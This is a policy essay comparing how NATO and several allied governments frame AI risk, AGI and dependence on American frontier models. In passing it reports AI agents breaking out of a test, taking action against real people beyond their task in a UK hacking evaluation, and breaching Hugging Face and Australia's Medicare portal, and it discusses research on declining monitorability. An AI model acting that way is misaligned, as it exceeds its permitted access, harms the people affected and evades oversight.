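NATO adopted its first AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in July 2024. The alliance did not release the full revision at the time, and its official summary gave few details, as Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) noted.

In that summary, NATO distinguishes narrow AI from frontier models that can do many complex tasks, and calls it vital to use generative AI "as soon as possible". The allies list nine outcomes they want, including a trained workforce, common standards, systems that work together and a network of test centers. Only one of the nine, on understanding AI better, mentions its risks. The allies call safety concerns "significant", particularly for military use, but the only threat they describe at any length is disinformation. They do not mention AGI or loss of control.

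The closest NATO members came to addressing loss of control over AI was a 2021 principle called governability, which requires that people be able to notice when an AI system behaves in unintended ways and switch it off. The Pentagon had adopted much the same rule in February 2020. This approach works well for a drone whose operator can turn it off, but it doesn't help much with a system that has copied itself onto someone else's computers.

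On April 9, 2025, NATO released its Science and Technology Organization's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045*, which lists a "race for AI and quantum superiority" among six trends that will shape the next twenty years. The chapter on this race is mostly about talent, data, research spending and China. It reports that between 2019 and 2023 China passed the United States in highly cited papers in all five areas of AI research where Americans had led. AGI gets one sentence, which says that if anyone develops it, its effects will be "even more revolutionary" than those of generative AI.

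The scientists gave no date or probability for that condition. A year later, most respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey expected AGI well within those twenty years. The scientists' advice is not NATO's official position, as their disclaimer says.

Habit may explain some of the reticence. Wilton Park's *Science and technology trends*, an account of a NATO workshop, describes how new technologies often go through inflated expectations and then disillusionment before they become productive. Someone who has watched several technologies follow this path will naturally see forecasts of AGI as inflated expectations. That is a sensible default, but AI differs from quantum sensors and hypersonic missiles in that it increasingly helps to design its own successors. *A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045* offers a simpler explanation, that a military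 alliance naturally emphasizes military uses. It criticizes the scientists for saying too little about public trust and data protection law.

### Why consensus favors adoption

NATO's 32 members decide by consensus rather than by vote, so a draft passes only if no government objects. If each government independently had a 95 percent chance of accepting a sentence about AGI, the chance that all 32 would accept it would be about 19 percent. If each had a 99 percent chance of accepting a sentence about shared data formats, the chance would be about 72 percent. In practice, governments bargain over disputed sentences, but they usually reach agreement by making them vaguer.

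A focus on adopting AI also suits NATO's role, which is largely to make its members' forces work together, since the members own nearly all the ships, aircraft and networks. A government that expects AGI by 2030 and one that considers it a marketing term can both agree that a Polish radar should be able to send data to a French missile battery. The strategy's omission of AGI is therefore good evidence of what 32 governments could agree on in 2024, but not of what any of them expected.

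The emphasis on adoption has grown since then. NATO describes its technology policies as groundwork for "rapid adoption". At the Hague summit in June 2025, the allies approved a plan to bring new technology into service within 24 months. Hegseth gave the Pentagon 30 days to adopt new commercial models.

That difference is part of a larger disagreement. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS, says European governments had assumed that American policy, and the weapons they buy from the United States, would stay within the principles the allies had agreed. The second Trump administration then dropped many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy because of competition with China. ICDS thinks Americans now treat speed as a priority in itself, while Europeans care more about using AI safely and accountably. Any future NATO text on loss of control would need approval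 from both.

NATO has become a large customer of OpenAI. On November 17, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* disclosed that the alliance had used up to 300 billion tokens a month with the company's cybersecurity models. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. An AI agent rereads much of its material at every step, so this total represents less work than it might suggest. If an agent reads 100,000 tokens at each of 1,000 steps, 300 billion tokens would cover 3,000 such jobs.

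*OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO operators also built and deployed their own AI agents in an exercise that month, with OpenAI's help. The exercise, held in Tallinn, emphasized human oversight, according to *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (Fox and Lion, 2026). It took place less than four months after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken out of a test.

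### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit, and put it in the science department rather than the Ministry of Defence. Now called the AI Security Institute, it describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security.

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Three days earlier, US Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The timing suggests that Kyle wanted a name the new US administration would accept, but he gave other reasons, and the United States didn't rename its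 own institute until June.

The UK's AI Security Institute has kept studying loss of control, though some people feared it would stop. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems and describes an "extraordinary pace" of development. In the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, officials said they were preparing for "the possibility of rapid transformative impacts" on society and national security. Their statement gives no date and doesn't use the term AGI, which puts it close to the position of the RAND analysts who want plans for several futures.

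In May 2026 the institute's researchers warned that AI systems would probably become harder to oversee, and they began to track the properties that make monitoring possible. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), published on December 2, found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. An agent that is hard to monitor isn't necessarily misbehaving, but developers can't yet guarantee that their agents will behave as intended, and weaker monitoring makes it harder to stop a misbehaving agent before it does harm.

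In August, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken "sustained action against real people" that went beyond their task. The testers had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened the agents' internet access, began to watch the tests as they ran and redesigned some of them. It could resume most of the work by October 1. Britain's testers are among the most experienced in any government, so the episode is a warning to less experienced institutes that copy their methods.

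The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". If so, testing a finished model before its release is too late to catch some of them. The institute wants to develop better practices with the companies and says it is not trying to impose requirements. It lists as a partner the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI's new name, so the US government's term "super intelligence" now appears in a British document too.

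### What MI5 and the defense planners say

Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave his annual speech on threats to the country on October 16, 2025. The speech, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025), was mainly about terrorists and hostile states, but he also said that MI5 had to prepare for "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control" (Insurance Journal, 2025). He said he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" but that it would be "reckless" to ignore AI's potential for harm. British spies had already begun work on the problem, according to LBC (2025).

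McCallum did not give a date or a probability, and what his staff are doing is secret. Still, it was unusual for a serving intelligence chief to say this in public. When the CIA's Michael Ellis discussed AGI that summer, he talked about what it could do for espionage. McCallum spoke nine months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

*AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reports that the head of MI5 announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre in a speech on October 13, 2026, and said terrorists were already using AI to improve their ability to carry out attacks. The summary in *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (Reuters, 2026) listed AI alongside hostile states. *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (Ronald and Paton Walsh, 2026) led with his warning about misuse, that AI could strengthen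 states and terrorists. The new center could also study autonomous AI, but press accounts don't make clear whether it will.

British defense planners have mostly treated AI as a tool. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027 that would connect sensors to weapons and help commanders choose targets quickly. The government accepted all 62 of the review's recommendations. The reviewers wanted AI throughout the armed forces, much as Hegseth did seven months later, but they were less impatient with testing.

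In the 2023 edition of the UK's national risk register, officials classed AI as a chronic risk, one that builds slowly, and gave disinformation and lost competitiveness as examples. They scored only acute risks, such as a pandemic or an attack on the power grid, and estimated the likelihood of attacks over two years and of accidents and natural disasters over five. An official who expected AGI in 2032 and thought it might escape control could not have recorded that risk in either category. The government has since moved chronic risks into a separate analysis, which gives slow dangers more room but doesn't solve the problem of a danger that is years away and would arrive suddenly.

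### Canada and Australia

Canada's defense ministry published a strategy in 2024 that focuses on using AI by 2030. That November, the government opened the Canadian AI Safety Institute with a budget of C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year.

*AI National Security Scenarios*, the Canadian document that takes AGI most seriously, calls for preparing for a full range of futures. It came out of a workshop run by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank in Ontario, so it is not evidence that the Canadian government expects AGI soon. Scenarios like these are useful to a country of Canada's size, which can't control whether the United States and China race but can decide in advance what it would ask of the United States and what it would do if the United States refused.

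Australia has had the most direct experience of a frontier AI incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

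The three months of silence are more worrying than the damage. Australia had announced an AI safety institute the previous November, and in May Britain's AI Security Institute agreed to share research and testing methods with it. Neither institute was responsible for watching for AI agents that had entered a government website. Australian law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report the most serious cyberattacks within 12 hours, but that duty falls on the victim, who may not have noticed the attack. If AI developers had a similar duty, the Australian government would have found out in June, provided that OpenAI knew by then what its agent had done.

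The breach also changed Australian policy. In December 2025 the government set aside plans for mandatory rules on high-risk AI and decided to rely mainly on existing laws, but it is now preparing tougher rules. Australian officials, like those in Washington, responded more to an incident than they had to forecasts.

### France, Germany, Japan and Israel

France's main concern is sovereignty. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the third global AI summit in February 2025, dropped "safety" from its title and used it to promote €109 billion of investment in French data centers. The armed forces have their own AI agency and an agreement to use models from Mistral, a Paris company. The prime minister's defense and security secretariat, which coordinates national security, also oversees INESIA, a small national institute for evaluating AI.

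German documents focus more on information security. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has published guidance on how language models leak data, produce false information and help attackers. Germany's June 2026 joint statement with Britain on developing advanced AI safely is the clearest sign that the German government is also interested in longer-term dangers.

Japan's defense ministry adopted its first AI policy in July 2024, partly because it was short of personnel. The year before, the armed forces had recruited only about half the people they wanted. A ministry that can't fully crew its ships will care more about software that can replace a watch officer than about whether AGI arrives in 2032. Japan also opened an AI safety institute in February 2024, nine months before Canada did.

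Israel probably has more experience using AI to select targets in war than any of these countries, but it publishes the least about where it thinks the technology is going. The defense ministry set up an AI and autonomy administration at the start of 2025. As far as outsiders can tell, its concern is military advantage over the next few years.

| | Official frame | Stated view of AGI | Body responsible | Access to frontier models |
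|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | Responsible but rapid adoption | Absent from the strategy's summary; one "if" from its scientists | No single one; its communications agency supplies the models | OpenAI's cyber models |
| Britain | Security risk and economic opportunity | No date; "rapid transformative impacts" possible | AI Security Institute, with the intelligence agencies | Tests before release, if companies agree |
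| Canada | Adoption, with some safety research | No clear official view | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Commercial products; anything more is unclear |
| Australia | Existing laws, now under review | No clear official view | Australian AI Safety Institute | Commercial products; anything more is unclear |
| France | Sovereignty | No clear official view | INESIA; the armed forces' AI agency | Mistral's models; OpenAI's cyber models |
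| Germany | Information security | No clear official view | BSI | OpenAI's cyber models |
| Japan | Relief for a labor shortage | No clear official view | Japan AI Safety Institute; defense ministry | Commercial products; anything more is unclear |
| Israel | Military advantage | No clear official view | Defense ministry | Commercial products; anything more is unclear |

These governments are more concerned than the third column suggests. All seven countries signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "unintended issues of control" and possibly catastrophic harm. But many other governments signed it too, including those of China and the United States, and it committed none of them to a date or a plan.

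### Dependence on American models

Before NATO's July 2026 summit in Ankara, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described European frustration at having to wait for models such as Mythos. At first, only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate Mythos. The subject was barely on the official agenda, although Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, said AI was "fundamentally changing the threat landscape". By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 after negotiations between Brussels and Anthropic, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (AFP, 2026).

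The wait matters because early access lets defenders repair their software first. If an American company finds a flaw in a widely used web browser, users in Denmark get the repair as quickly as users in the United States. But a flaw in a program that only Danish tax offices use will remain until a Danish defender gets access to an equally good model and looks for it. Fox and Lion reported that ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software used across EU institutions. In a wider review that used several companies' models on 27 projects, maintainers confirmed about 84 of 88 suspected flaws (95 percent).

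Even Britain's access is insecure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that its institute has no legal power to make companies hand over a model. In September the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access returned after 17 days. Under the June executive order, the American government can have a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, so an ally that has to wait may see the model only shortly before everyone else does.

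This could make allies less candid, since an institute that depends on the goodwill of companies or the White House has a reason to avoid criticizing the companies' products or American policy. However, the December findings on monitoring suggest that the British institute still publishes unwelcome results.

Allies have no good alternatives to American AI. They can download open models and run them on their own computers, where Washington cannot switch them off, but the best of these are Chinese and about half a year behind the American frontier. ICDS wants Europeans to build their own AI industry and be able to use advanced models in war without the United States, which would take years. Even a rich ally with close ties to Washington can suddenly lose a service. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some of its cloud and AI services after reports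 that the unit had used them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls.

### Dependence on American intelligence

Britain, Canada and Australia share a great deal of intelligence with the United States, and other allies get some of it. Allies don't always believe what they receive. In early 2022, French and German officials doubted warnings from American and British agencies that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, partly because they remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

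Allies would find a warning about AI harder to judge, because the country giving it also sells the product. If the United States told Germany that a new American model was too dangerous to share, German officials might wonder whether the aim was to protect Germany, American companies or the American lead in AI. They couldn't test the unreleased model without an invitation. They could more easily check a warning about a Chinese model, since they can test most of those themselves, as Britain's institute did with Kimi K3.

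### Where allies were ahead of Washington

Britain gets a little too much credit for being first to spot the danger of losing control of AI. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said on October 26, 2023 that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. Four days later, President Biden signed an executive order that defined the most dangerous models to include those that could evade human control by deception. The governments differed more in what they did afterward. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, though some of the testing it had led to survived, while Britain's AI Security Institute carried on through a change of government and a change of name. That continuity allowed its researchers to predict in May 2026 that monitoring would get harder, and then to measure the difficulty.

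Britain may also have paid more attention to the hazards because it can't win a race to AGI, which gives its officials less reason to think about the rewards of winning. But France can't win either, and its leaders have talked more about investment, so a country's position in the race doesn't determine its view.

The European Union went further than Britain in law. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the accompanying voluntary code of practice lists loss of control as one of four such risks to consider. The act exempts AI used only for defense or national security, so it doesn't cover a system built for French artillery, though it does cover a chatbot the French defense ministry buys for its clerks. The United States still has no comparable federal law.

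European governments worried about relying on American technology companies long before the Pentagon learned the risks of depending on one supplier from its dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon could respond by ordering its agencies to use several American companies. Doing the same would make Denmark or Japan less vulnerable to one company withdrawing its model, but not to Washington telling all of them to withdraw theirs.
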